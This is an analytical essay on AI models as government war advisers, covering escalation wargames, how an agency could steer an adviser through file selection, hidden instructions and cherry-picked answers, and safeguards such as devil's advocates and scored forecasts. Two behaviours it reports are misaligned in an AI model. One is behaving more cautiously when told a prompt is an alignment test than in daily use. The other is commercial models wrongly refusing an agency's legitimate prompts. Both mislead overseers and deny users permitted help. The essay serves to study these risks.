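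In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated the dispute over the American push to acquire Greenland. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. They counted military posturing, economic pressure, aggressive rhetoric and threats to leave an alliance as escalation. In the English-language runs, escalation made up 10.7% of actions when the prompt added no particular emphasis and 28.6% when it presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more with the second prompt, though Claude Opus 4.7 hardly changed.

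When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, the figure was 10.9%. That is far below the figure when the prompt stressed coercion, but no lower than when it had no emphasis. A real adviser's prompts would include both legal language and coercion, and this comparison does not show that the legal language would lower the figure in that case.

Adl and Williams found that 317 of their 2,572 English-language games appear to be mock runs, in which a stand-in program supplied the answers. The number of observations in the main analysis implies that it includes these runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the change under coercion is probably right, because the rise is large and appears for every model.

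More escalation also did not always indicate bad judgment, because the measure combines all six players. If Denmark strengthens its forces in response to American pressure, that counts as escalation, even though balance-of-power theory predicts such resistance. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games the researchers considered clean. A leader who expected threats to persuade Denmark could have learned from that result.

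An earlier experiment found models more cautious in international disputes. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, choices with the same average gain but different risks. One option guaranteed half a point, another had a 50% chance of one point, and the riskiest had a 25% chance of two points. In a sports story about a losing team, the models took the riskiest option 86% of the time. In three English-language stories about international disputes, they took it only once in more than 700 decisions. Payne suggests that the language of statecraft leads models to act like responsible officials.

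The models were less cautious when facing a loss. In a border dispute, they chose the middle option, matching the rival's move, 32% of the time when they stood to gain territory and 75% when they stood to lose it, although the odds and the size of the payoffs were identical. The difference came from the story, since GPT-4o and o3 were indifferent between the options every time Payne gave them only the mathematics. Advocates of expansion often describe it as a way to prevent losses, citing encirclement or falling dominoes, and that description alone might make a model accept more risk.

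The two sets of results are compatible. In the 2025 experiment, the models made a single choice and had a moderate option that looked tough enough, whereas in the nuclear crises they spent many turns facing an opponent who might exploit any restraint. A one-question test may therefore not show how a model would behave over a long confrontation.

### What moves a model towards war

In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin (2025) tried to measure how much different considerations affect a model's decision to fight. Chupilkin told GPT-4o-mini that it led a nuclear-armed power and asked it to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it was to order an invasion within a month. The five scenarios resembled the invasions of Iraq and Ukraine, the intervention in Libya, a Chinese attack on Taiwan and an American defence of the island.

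Each scenario had seven details that could take either of two values, which makes 128 combinations (2⁷). Five scenarios gave 640 vignettes, and the model answered each one 100 times, for 64,000 answers in all. Because every combination appeared equally often, the experiment could isolate the average effect of each detail:

| Detail | Lower value | Higher value | Effect of the higher value on the score |
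|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic support | 25% | 65% | +25.6 |
| Chance of quick victory | 30% or less | 70% or more | +22.9 |
| International condemnation | Limited | Universal | −8.9 |
| Deaths among the invader's troops | 1,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −7.6 |
| Economic loss | 2% of GDP or less | 5% or more | −6.5 |
| Civilian deaths in the invaded country | 5,000 or fewer | 10,000 or more | −5.7 |
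| Window of opportunity | Stable for a year | Closing soon | +1.1 |

The abstract puts the effect of the costs at around half that of victory and support, but in the table, victory and support each have between 2.5 and 4.5 times the effect of any single cost. Part of this gap may come from the chosen values. Civilian deaths might only double between the two versions, while the chance of victory goes from poor to good. A version with 500,000 civilian deaths could have given a different ranking.

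The two strongest influences also reinforced each other. The paper's regressions imply an average score of about 15 when the chance of victory and support were both low, roughly 30 when only one was high, and about 63 when both were high. Drawbacks also mattered more when the war looked attractive. Universal condemnation took about 14 points off the score when victory was likely, but only 4 when it was unlikely.

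These results matter because promoters of expansion try hardest to influence the same two inputs. A navy makes victory look more likely when it describes its rival as weak. A press campaign can raise domestic support, as the Bush administration's seems to have done before the Iraq war. A model that behaved like GPT-4o-mini would have treated that increased support as a further reason to invade.

Any sensible leader should consider the chance of victory, so the danger with that input lies in the source of the estimate. Public support may help a government sustain a war, but it is weak evidence that the war is wise, particularly when the government itself created that support. An honest adviser would examine why public opinion had changed.

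The experiment does not show that models are easy to fool. The prompt presented the figures as analysts' findings and asked for a number, so the model had little opportunity to question them. The experiment also used a small, inexpensive model that is now well out of date.

Chupilkin repeated the Ukraine-like scenario with four other models of that period and called the results remarkably consistent, but they varied more than that description suggests. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed a weaker version of the pattern. International condemnation had the largest influence on GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became less willing to invade when victory was likely, and much more willing when the window of opportunity was closing.

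GPT-4o's average score was only 2.1, and it scored above 50 in about one answer in a thousand. An adviser that rejects nearly every invasion, whatever the facts, gives a leader no information about the one under discussion. A determined leader would soon learn to discount it.

In September 2026, Chupilkin published a better replication that tested 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used a single scenario with five details, each described only as "low" or "high". The chance of success again had the largest effect on average, at 1.14 standard deviations, followed by civilian deaths at 0.81 and domestic support at 0.60. Military deaths and economic loss each had at most about half the effect of domestic support.

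The finding about victory has held up well, but the one about public support has held up only partly. Newer models seem to give more weight to civilians, although the change in wording could explain some of the difference.

In the same study, average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. All 20 models became less willing. Domestic support and the chance of success had less influence on their answers, while civilian deaths had about the same influence. A ministry that announces the purpose of a safety test may therefore see more restraint than its staff will see in daily use.

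### Which results apply to advisers

Researchers have mostly studied models as leaders when they measured what drives a decision, and as advisers when they measured how often models recommend escalation. The evidence for an AI adviser is therefore uneven:

| Finding | When the model leads | When the model advises |
|---|---|---|
| The wording or goal changes the decision | Yes, often greatly | Yes, for some models |
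| Models differ widely from one another | Yes | Yes |
| Models avoid all-out nuclear attack | Usually | Usually, but often not when told to win |
| Models refuse to make concessions | Yes, in 21 simulated crises | Not tested, because the options left concessions out |
| The chance of victory matters most | Yes, for most recent models | Not tested |

The first two findings have the best support, and both mean that it matters which model a state chooses and how it configures it. The refusal to concede is much harder to apply to advisers. A model playing a leader may treat concession as losing the game, but the same model could suggest a compromise to a minister who asked for one. The arms-control answers that proposed conditional cooperation are weak evidence for this, because arms control is very different from a losing war.

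Experimenters could test directly whether a model judges differently as a leader than as an adviser. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), an experiment on business investment, has a model play an executive deciding where to put more money after an earlier investment succeeded or failed. In another part, the model plays an adviser who evaluates a vice-president's plan and had no role in the original decision. Overexpansion often involves deciding whether to reinforce a failing campaign. A version of the experiment about war could put that question to a model, once as the leader who began the campaign and once as an outside adviser.

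Even a good test of a model's advice would not fully show how the model would perform in a real ministry. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of legal and moral risk in military choices, warns that its results do not predict how models tuned for military use would behave. Its simulation also left out random events and uncertain information, which both matter a great deal in war.

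The best AI systems do well in forecasting contests, where they must estimate probabilities themselves. Chupilkin's experiments instead give the model the probability and test what it would do with it. Since forecasting is the stronger ability, a ministry could have the AI estimate the chance of victory before showing it the figure from the service that wants the war. In the 2025 experiment, cutting that chance from 70% to 30% would have lowered the average score from about 63 to 32, even with most of the public still in favour of invading.

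## Who controls what a government's AI adviser sees and says

Asking an AI for its own estimate first helps only if the agency that wants the war does not also run the AI. An agency can control an AI's advice through ordinary administrative choices, without forging a document or telling the model to lie. Each choice may look reasonable to the person who makes it.

### How an agency captures an adviser

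Suppose a navy wants the government to seize an island and runs its own AI adviser. Its staff choose which files the AI can search. They include reports on the island's weak garrison and leave out a foreign ministry cable in which a neighbouring power promises to defend it. The models in Chupilkin's experiments relied heavily on the stated chance of victory, so a navy that controls that figure may not need to control much else. The diplomat who wrote the cable would notice the omission after seeing the list of files, but the minister who reads the AI's answer has no sign that anything is missing.

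The navy also writes the question. If it asks "How many ships would we need to take the island within a week?", the AI adviser can answer correctly without addressing whether taking it would start a larger war. Of the navy's choices, the wording of the question is the easiest for an outsider to challenge, as long as the briefing quotes the question with the answer.

An AI adviser receives standing instructions before the user's question, and users usually don't see them. An instruction such as "assume that current deterrence policy succeeds" is sensible when planners are calculating fuel supplies, but it settles the main issue in advance when a cabinet is debating war. The engineers who maintain the system can read the instruction, but in this example they work for the navy, so an objection would have to come from an auditor who can also read it.

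If one company's model keeps raising awkward points, the navy can buy another. Procurement officials and legislators might ask why. The losing company has a strong motive to complain, but it also hopes to win the navy back as a customer. Finally, the staff choose which answers to send to the cabinet. If there were a complete log, someone outside the navy with the right to read it could see which answers the staff held back.

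These choices can add up to a large error even when each has a modest effect. If the operation has a 20% chance of success (odds of 1 to 4) and each of the five choices doubles the apparent odds, the cabinet will hear odds of 8 to 1, or 89%. An inspector who examined only one choice would find that it moved the estimate from 20% to 33%, which could pass for an honest difference of opinion.

### Measuring progress in Vietnam

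The American military built an early system with several of these weaknesses. In October 1966 the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, asked the CIA for a computerised way to measure progress in the Vietnamese countryside. Belcher's *Sensing, Territory, Population* describes the result, the Hamlet Evaluation System, which three people designed in about two weeks. Every month, American advisers in roughly 240 districts graded each hamlet from A (best) to E on 18 indicators of security and development. A computer in Saigon turned the grades into maps and national statistics.

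The advisers seldom spoke Vietnamese and relied on local officials for much of what they reported. Villagers had reason to withhold information, because they risked their lives if Communist guerrillas saw them helping a foreign soldier. Superiors wanted to see improvement, which gave the people reporting to them a reason to make the figures look better.

The definition of "secure" caused further trouble. In December 1967 reporters pressed Robert Komer, who ran the American pacification programme, about a rise of 500,000 in the "secure" population in a year when about as many villagers had entered refugee camps. Komer did not deny that the system might be counting refugees as secure, and argued that people who came into secured areas improved the security figures. On that definition, an air raid that drove villagers from their homes could count as progress. George Allen, one of the system's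 designers, said in 1985 that some 2,000 of the original 13,000 hamlets had disappeared, mainly because of American bombing and other operations.

Averaging the scores could also hide danger, as Cooper, Corson and colleagues (1972) explain in *The American Experience with Pacification in Vietnam*, a since-declassified study. The computer gave all 18 indicators equal weight, and half of them concerned development. A hamlet with a D (2 points) on every security indicator and a B (4 points) on every development indicator averaged 3, which made it a C. Officials counted C hamlets as relatively secure, though many were not.

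The usual explanation for the system's optimism is that the officers who reported progress had careers that depended on it. The evidence for this is mixed. Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) visited 40 districts for the US Army's *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* and concluded that advisers were not inflating their grades. Staff in the provinces denied using the scores to assess advisers, and only one adviser admitted to considering how a superior would react. But officers had little reason to admit inflating grades in a study that the Army had commissioned.

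The study's own figures are less comforting. In the 28 cases where its analysts formed their own view of the hamlets, advisers agreed with them in 20, gave a higher grade in seven and a lower one in one. If errors in both directions were equally likely, at least seven of the eight disagreements would be higher grades about 4% of the time. None of the ten advisers with fewer than 40 hamlets graded higher than the analysts, while three of the five with 80 or more did. The groups are tiny, but this suggests that overstretched advisers accepted what local officials told them. An AI would have made the same mistake from the same reports, even with no career to protect.

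People outside the programme objected, though late. The system failed to predict the Communists' Tet Offensive of January 1968, and that December Representative John Tunney told Congress that accurate results were impossible, calling it "garbage in, garbage out". Komer had kept a small group of checkers, many of them outstanding former advisers, who could send Vietnamese teams to regrade a district. According to Cooper and colleagues, the group's work became more routine after Komer left in mid-1968. After a revision in 1970, advisers answered detailed questions and headquarters calculated the scores, using a method that advisers were not supposed to be able to anticipate. This made the scores harder to manipulate, but headquarters still depended on the same advisers for the facts.

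The system's audience mattered as much as its inputs. Pool and colleagues found that regional headquarters mostly used it to prepare briefings and rarely to manage operations. Komer later conceded that officials had used its totals simplistically to promote an idea of progress. It is much harder to show that the totals prolonged the war, because leaders who considered the loss of South Vietnam unthinkable had other reasons to stay.

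### The KGB's computer and the search for signs of attack

*The Soviet "War Scare"*, a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, describes a KGB computer program that compared Soviet power with American power. The board reviews intelligence for the White House, and the government declassified the report in 2015 with some passages removed. According to the report, the program weighed about 40,000 items covering military, political and economic factors that Soviet analysts believed had been decisive in the Second World War. The United States always scored 100. The KGB thought the Soviet Union needed at least 60 to be safe, and by 1984 the Soviet score had dropped to 45.

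The program was meant to show when Soviet weakness might tempt Washington into a surprise nuclear attack. A linked effort called RYAN, after the Russian words for such an attack, began in 1981 and had KGB officers abroad look for preparations. The historian Christopher Andrew and Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, published many of the orders in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991). Moscow asked how many windows were lit in government buildings at night and whether the authorities were collecting more blood. It also asked how much donors were paid, apparently unaware that British donors gave blood without payment.

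Officers who watch for a list of signs like this will nearly always see some of them. Suppose there are 20 signs, and each has a 20% chance of appearing in any peaceful week for an innocent reason. On average, officers would see four each week. If the signs are independent, they would see none only about once in 87 weeks (0.8²⁰ is about 1.2%). Headquarters could learn from such reports only by comparing them with what officers see in normal weeks.

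Gordievsky said that officers in London did not expect an attack but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports increased the alarm in Moscow. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, wrote in his memoirs that he considered the exercise a waste of time but could not question the order.

RYAN amplified fear rather than confidence in expansion, so it is limited evidence about strategic myths. A leader who believes that his country has less than half its rival's strength has little basis for claiming that conquest would be easy. In Snyder's theory, fear can still support expansion if people come to think that only striking first will make them safe, but Soviet leaders did not reach that conclusion. The case is evidence that an agency's own assumption can be reported back to it as intelligence, but not that the result will favour war. The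 fear also seems to have begun with the leadership, particularly Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB and then the country, rather than with an interest group that stood to gain.

Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), Simon Miles uses records from former Warsaw Pact states to argue that RYAN was nowhere near operational during the November 1983 NATO exercise that supposedly almost led to war. If Miles is right, bad machine analysis had less influence on Soviet leaders than the popular account implies.

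### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government that uses commercial AI has to deal with a supplier that has its own views about how the product should be used, which neither McNamara nor Andropov had to do. The American government has tried to limit the influence of those views. In the military AI strategy he issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He also rejected models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and asked for objectivity tests to guide purchasing.

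Such tests could help or harm an adviser's independence. They might expose a slanted model if outsiders wrote them using questions with checkable answers, but a department that wrote its own tests might count disagreement with the department as a sign of bias.

The "any lawful use" clause led to a public break with Anthropic, whose model, Claude, American defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. The fullest record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal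 agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries, and barred military contractors from doing business with it.

The Pentagon mainly argues that elected leaders and the officials they appoint should decide how the armed forces use lawful technology. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a war, and that a model might contain hidden biases. He later said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation and that it accepted that the department makes military decisions.

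Courts have split over the case, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also noted the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said that the government would probably appeal.
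- On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the separate designation by two votes to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the retaliation claim and thought it reasonable to worry that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause an operation to fail.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, and it was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

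Neither of Anthropic's restrictions concerned advice on whether to fight. The company's terms for the Pentagon already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and would not have stopped a planner from asking Claude how to invade a country. The dispute is therefore only indirect evidence about strategic myths, but the court record is unusually informative about who can see what.

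According to the undisputed evidence, Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. A monitor on the government version gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores. In the example of the island, the supplier would not know which files the navy had loaded, what it had asked, or which answers it had thrown away. The supplier could object to the terms of a contract but could not discover most misuse afterwards.

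Asking about a model's use can also be risky for a supplier. Michael distrusted Anthropic partly because one of its executives had questioned a contractor about the technology's use in an operation, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that the September decision may make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the department. Anthropic argued more broadly in its request for a rehearing that companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

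But the exclusion attracted a great deal of attention. Retired officers, former national security officials, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed or joined briefs supporting Anthropic. An agency has to explain itself when it replaces a supplier after a public dispute, but it may never have to if it quietly lets a contract expire because the model's advice kept conflicting with its plans.

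### China's rules and its army's models

China's government regulates the output of AI models offered to the public. Its interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require public services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. They also require providers to make answers more accurate. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. A 2024 technical standard adds test questions that a model should refuse at least 95% of the time. The government says it aims to encourage healthy development of the technology and to protect national security and the public interest.

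These rules do not cover organisations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public, so the army may use models that do not comply with them. In practice, it uses products that companies built for the public. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese military procurement notices from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models far more often than Alibaba's. Reuters linked this preference to the army's wish to depend less on Western technology. A year earlier, it reported that researchers with military ties had adapted Meta's Llama, so Chinese developers have not always insisted on a domestic model.

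A model keeps its training when it is moved from a public website to a military network, so an army that adopts DeepSeek's models probably also gets their leaning towards China. If the army wanted franker advice, for example on how strongly the people of Taiwan would resist an invasion, it might have to retrain the model, which would require an officer to request a system that departs from the official account of Taiwan. It is not known whether any officer has done so, or how the army's models answer questions about Taiwan.

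Chinese suppliers are less able than Anthropic to object to their government's demands. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support the state's intelligence work, and a company would be unlikely to win a court case against the defence ministry. The US government mainly wants suppliers to stop restricting what its forces do with a model, whereas the Chinese government restricts what a model tells the public. The Chinese restrictions threaten an adviser's honesty more directly because they change its answers.

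### Would sharing or competition make capture harder?

Giving every agency the same model would make capture harder. In August 2025 Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of the federal government, announced an agreement to offer Claude to all three branches. Under such an arrangement, a treasury that doubted the navy's forecast could ask the same model the same question using the treasury's own files. If the answers differed by more than the model's usual variation, the cause would have to be the files, the wording or the instructions, all of which people can inspect. If the agencies used different models, they would be left arguing about which model was better.

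A common model would also spread its own errors to every department, and a president can remove it with a single order. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared platform on the day of President Trump's order. The State Department began cancelling its use of the company's products, and within a week the Treasury had removed them. Nothing in the court's account suggests that these departments had complaints of their own about Claude. Sharing a model therefore makes it easier for a president to capture, even though it makes it harder for a navy to do so.

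Competition between suppliers can also either expose a bad plan or help its supporters justify it. Suppose three companies' models each have an independent 50% chance of endorsing a bad plan and otherwise object to it. The chance of at least one objection is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³), and so is the chance of at least one endorsement. A cabinet office that consults all three and reads every answer will probably see an objection, but a navy that wants an endorsement will probably get one too, and can forward only that answer.

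Hegseth used competition in the second way in February, when he told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were understandable but that he had many other vendors who had never raised them. Real suppliers are also less independent than the three in the example, because they train on much of the same text and those that sell to the Pentagon must accept the same clause on lawful use. Having several suppliers would protect a government best if the office that chose between them had no stake in the plan.

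Any of these arrangements gives the companies power. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude was refusing some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the court saw no sign of malice. Still, a company's general safety settings had briefly limited what a government body could ask. A similar fault in a war ministry's adviser could be harder to spot if the model gave weaker answers instead of refusing. A change in post-training could shift the estimates of every ministry that adopted the new version.

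The Pentagon's worry about hidden bias is therefore reasonable, though it applies to every supplier. The department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it, comparing its answers with those of people and earlier models. These tests can detect a sudden change but may miss a slant that all the models share.

Suppliers may also have a financial stake in the advice. A company that earns more as the armed forces grow has some of the same reasons to favour expansion as the steelmakers in Snyder's account of imperial Germany. No public evidence shows that an AI company has tilted its model to favour expansion, and Anthropic's two restrictions put military revenue at risk. But a government that gave up its power to replace suppliers would have little protection against a company that did tilt its model. The same power also lets an agency drop a supplier whose model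 predicts that a war will go badly.

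## Safeguards meant to keep an AI adviser independent

An agency is poorly placed to protect an AI model's independence if it can drop any supplier whose model predicts a costly war. Intelligence services and armed forces had the same problem with human critics long before AI, and their experience helps show which safeguards are likely to last.

### Devil's advocates after the 1973 war

On 6 October 1973, the day Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, a CIA bulletin judged that a military adventure would be "suicidal" for Syria's president. William Colby, who had become head of American intelligence a month earlier, concluded that analysts had failed more because they misread the facts than because they lacked them. He asked his staff for a way to challenge the consensus automatically, and by November 1974 they had tried using a devil's advocate three times.

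The staff also interviewed the managers who would have to work under a permanent system, and most of them opposed it. Some said that playing a role pushes an advocate to take increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One asked what policymakers could do with a contrary view that the analysts had no reason to believe. These objections are serious, but the staff also noticed that managers preferred the versions least likely to have any effect. In February 1975 General Samuel Wilson proposed a compromise that would use an advocate only for papers that were unusually important or controversial, or where a mistake would do great harm. No known record shows that Colby acted on it.

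Outside critics can also make a threat look bigger. In 1976 a White House advisory board persuaded the government to let outside teams compete with the CIA's analysts in assessing Soviet power. The teams on air defence and missile accuracy worked quietly and constructively. The team on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, wrote a long attack on the analysts, which soon leaked and was used by opponents of détente. A government that picks its critics for their hawkish views can spread a strategic myth while presenting it as independent analysis.

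### Red teams after Iraq

Military red teams, which look for weak assumptions in their own side's plans, lasted longer. The US Army founded a school for them in 2004, after the planning failures in Iraq, and Gerber recalls that many commands had a team within a decade. The school closed in 2021. Many commands kept only the staff who imitate the enemy in exercises. Those exercises can miss false assumptions in a plan, such as a mistaken belief about an ally.

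Gerber's team at Central Command questioned such a belief in 2013, when it warned that Afghan forces might not be able to hold off the Taliban alone. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021. As with the team's warning about Assad, the planners accepted the point, but no rule required them to present it to the decision-makers. Gerber advocates red teams and does not count the warnings that turned out wrong, so these two successes are weak evidence of how good the teams were, though they are better evidence that a team can be right without changing anything.

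Van Evera's theory explains much of this history. Critics inconvenience the same officials who decide their budget and audience. Everyone sees the delay a good objection causes, but not the failure it prevents. Critics gain support for a few years after a disaster. Colby's effort followed the 1973 war, and the CIA set up its Red Cell, a small unit for unconventional analysis, within days of the September 11 attacks.

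A leader also learns less from routine dissent, as from a model that rejects nearly every invasion, because the objection comes whatever the plan's merits. Only the advocate's reasons are useful, and a busy leader may stop reading them.

An AI devil's advocate would remove some of the reasons for cutting critics, since it can object to a plan in minutes and doesn't need a staff college to train it, but it might be even easier to ignore than a human one.

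### AI devil's advocates in group decisions

The Chief Skeptic that Woolley and McConnell propose for military planners is untested, but researchers have tried simpler programs on small groups. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had 138 groups of three choose the best of three candidates for an academic post. All members saw the same four ratings of each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others did not. A group could identify the best candidate only by pooling this private information. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI that was not given the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when people agreed too quickly.

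All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the groups with AI and 32.6% of those without. The experiment did not separate the effect of devil's advocacy from that of the summaries and prompts. Groups also counted as successful only if they voted unanimously, and the AI made unanimous votes much more common, so part of the gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgement. Still, when the AI addressed the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI.

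Everyone in that experiment earned a bonus if the group got the answer right. But a navy that wants a war has reasons to withhold information that only it has, and a chatbot's request to share it is unlikely to change those reasons.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested conditions closer to those in a cabinet. They formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", gave the junior a different view, and told the junior that the seniors would decide on a bonus. In some discussions, an AI raised its own counterarguments. In others, it also received the junior's objections privately and posted them as its own.

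The AI had little effect on final decisions, which matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Juniors who sent their objections through the AI felt less safe than with no AI at all (3.2 against 4.3 on a seven-point scale), apparently because they saw the group dismiss their ideas. The task had no correct answer, so we can't say the seniors should have given way. But the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes an AI can safely deliver a warning that an official is too frightened to give.

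Juniors were more satisfied when the AI made its own arguments, even though the outcome hardly changed. That could itself be a danger, because a ruler might install an AI critic to make the staff feel that someone has argued the other side. Too much criticism could be a problem as well. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which describes an earlier trial of an AI devil's advocate, suggests that constant challenge could overload a group until it no longer wants to use the system, roughly as happened with the red teams.

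### Hiding the leader's preference

An official with no stake in the plan could remove any sign of the minister's view from a question before it goes to the AI, so that the model can't tailor its answer to that view. The tests described earlier offer some indirect evidence that this would help. Models did much worse at simple arithmetic after a user stated a false sum, so leaving out the statement should prevent that error. Withholding an opinion will probably also work better than telling the model to disregard it, since instructions to be fair have done little to remove national bias.

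A question about war reveals much more about the answer the asker wants than an arithmetic problem does. The leader's speeches may be in the model's training data or turn up in a news search, and a request for "options to restore deterrence" shows what the staff hope to hear. The cabinet's own officials could test whether the model tailors its answers to the asker by posing the same question twice, once as a supporter of the plan and once as an opponent. If the model puts the chance of success at 75% for the supporter and 45% for the opponent, at least one of the answers depends on who is asking. The test doesn't show the true chance of success, which may not be between the two figures.

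A minister who dislikes the neutral answer can easily defeat the safeguard by opening another chat and stating a preference. The safeguard protects leaders who want an honest estimate and might otherwise bias it by accident.

### Asking several models

Consulting models from different makers guards against one company's slant or one faulty update, but it protects less against errors the models share. Every model that CSIS tested tended to recommend more escalation when advising the United States and Britain than when advising Russia and China, so an American president who consulted all of them would have received advice with the same bias from each.

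Shared errors reduce the value of a panel of AI advisers. Three independent models that each endorse a bad plan half the time will all endorse it in 12.5% of cases. If a shared blind spot makes them all endorse it in 30% of cases, and their errors are otherwise independent, all three will endorse it about 32% of the time, even though each model's overall error rate is still half. Adding more models cannot bring that figure below 30%. A government would gain more from one source with different information, such as a diplomat who has lived in the country in question, than from a fourth model.

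The panel also has to be set in advance, and every answer has to go to the cabinet. Otherwise, an agency can still forward only the answer it likes.

### Changing the settings and the prompt

Some researchers think users can control a model's aggression without technical skill. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reused a wargame in which five earlier models had all tended to escalate suddenly. Eight simulated countries, all played by the small open model Mistral-7B, chose from a list of 27 actions each day for 14 days. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

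Elbaum and Panter varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, and separately added short passages to the prompt. They ran each version ten times:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
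| Write first about balancing goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write first about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

No nuclear actions occurred under the de-escalation prompt, though there had been only about six in all ten unmodified runs combined. The countries still escalated as the game went on. By the last day, the average score was 11.1 in the unmodified runs and about 6.5 with the prompt.

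The summary of research reduced aggression least, which suggests that giving a model good theory matters less than making it work through a particular question before it acts. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that easy changes can make one weak model much less aggressive in a game that starts without a conflict. It did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a lower score means more restraint but not necessarily better judgement.

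Lowering a model's temperature, which makes its answers less random, makes it harder for an aide to ask the same question five times and pick the answer that suits. But it can also hide the model's uncertainty, because a model that would otherwise alternate between two options will give the same one nearly every time. It also doesn't make different models agree, since an earlier benchmark found large differences between models at a temperature of zero.

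Adding "consider de-escalation" to the prompt works for a government that already wants restraint, but an agency that can add that instruction can also reverse its effect by replacing it with "consider how to show resolve". Touchent's models became far more aggressive when told that their leaders expected to win.

### Recording forecasts and scoring them

A dated forecast makes it harder for officials to claim afterwards that nobody could have known. It also forces them to define words like "quick" or "cheap". Gerber suggests using forecasts as alarms during planning. If a plan assumes that a partner's army will hold, and the forecast probability of that keeps falling, the planners have to reopen the plan.

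Scoring the forecasts is harder when the worst outcomes are rare. A common method is the Brier score, the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose each of a series of operations really has a 20% chance of disaster. One adviser correctly says 20% every time, while an overconfident one says 5%:

| | Adviser who says 20% | Adviser who says 5% |
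|---|---|---|
| Score if there is no disaster | 0.04 | 0.0025 |
| Score if there is a disaster | 0.64 | 0.9025 |
| Average over many operations | 0.16 | 0.18 |

The honest adviser scores better in the long run, but after a single operation the overconfident one has an 80% chance of being ahead. After ten operations that chance is still about 38%, so scoring alone does not solve the problem that Axelrod and Page describe.

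Scoring an adviser's forecasts would be more useful if the government asked many smaller questions about each operation, such as whether an ally will open its bases or how many interceptor missiles will be used in the first week. The answers would come quickly and could reveal an adviser that is always too optimistic, though they would not prove that an adviser understands the long-run effects of conquest. An agency could still cheat by choosing easy questions, so someone outside the agency should choose them.

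### Training the model and the user

Jonathan Kwik, of the Asser Institute, argues that no single remedy for sycophancy in military AI is enough. Developers can reduce it, for example by fine-tuning the model, but can't remove it at the design stage, so armed forces also have to train the people who use the model. Kwik also proposes tools and procedures to limit the damage when both measures fail.

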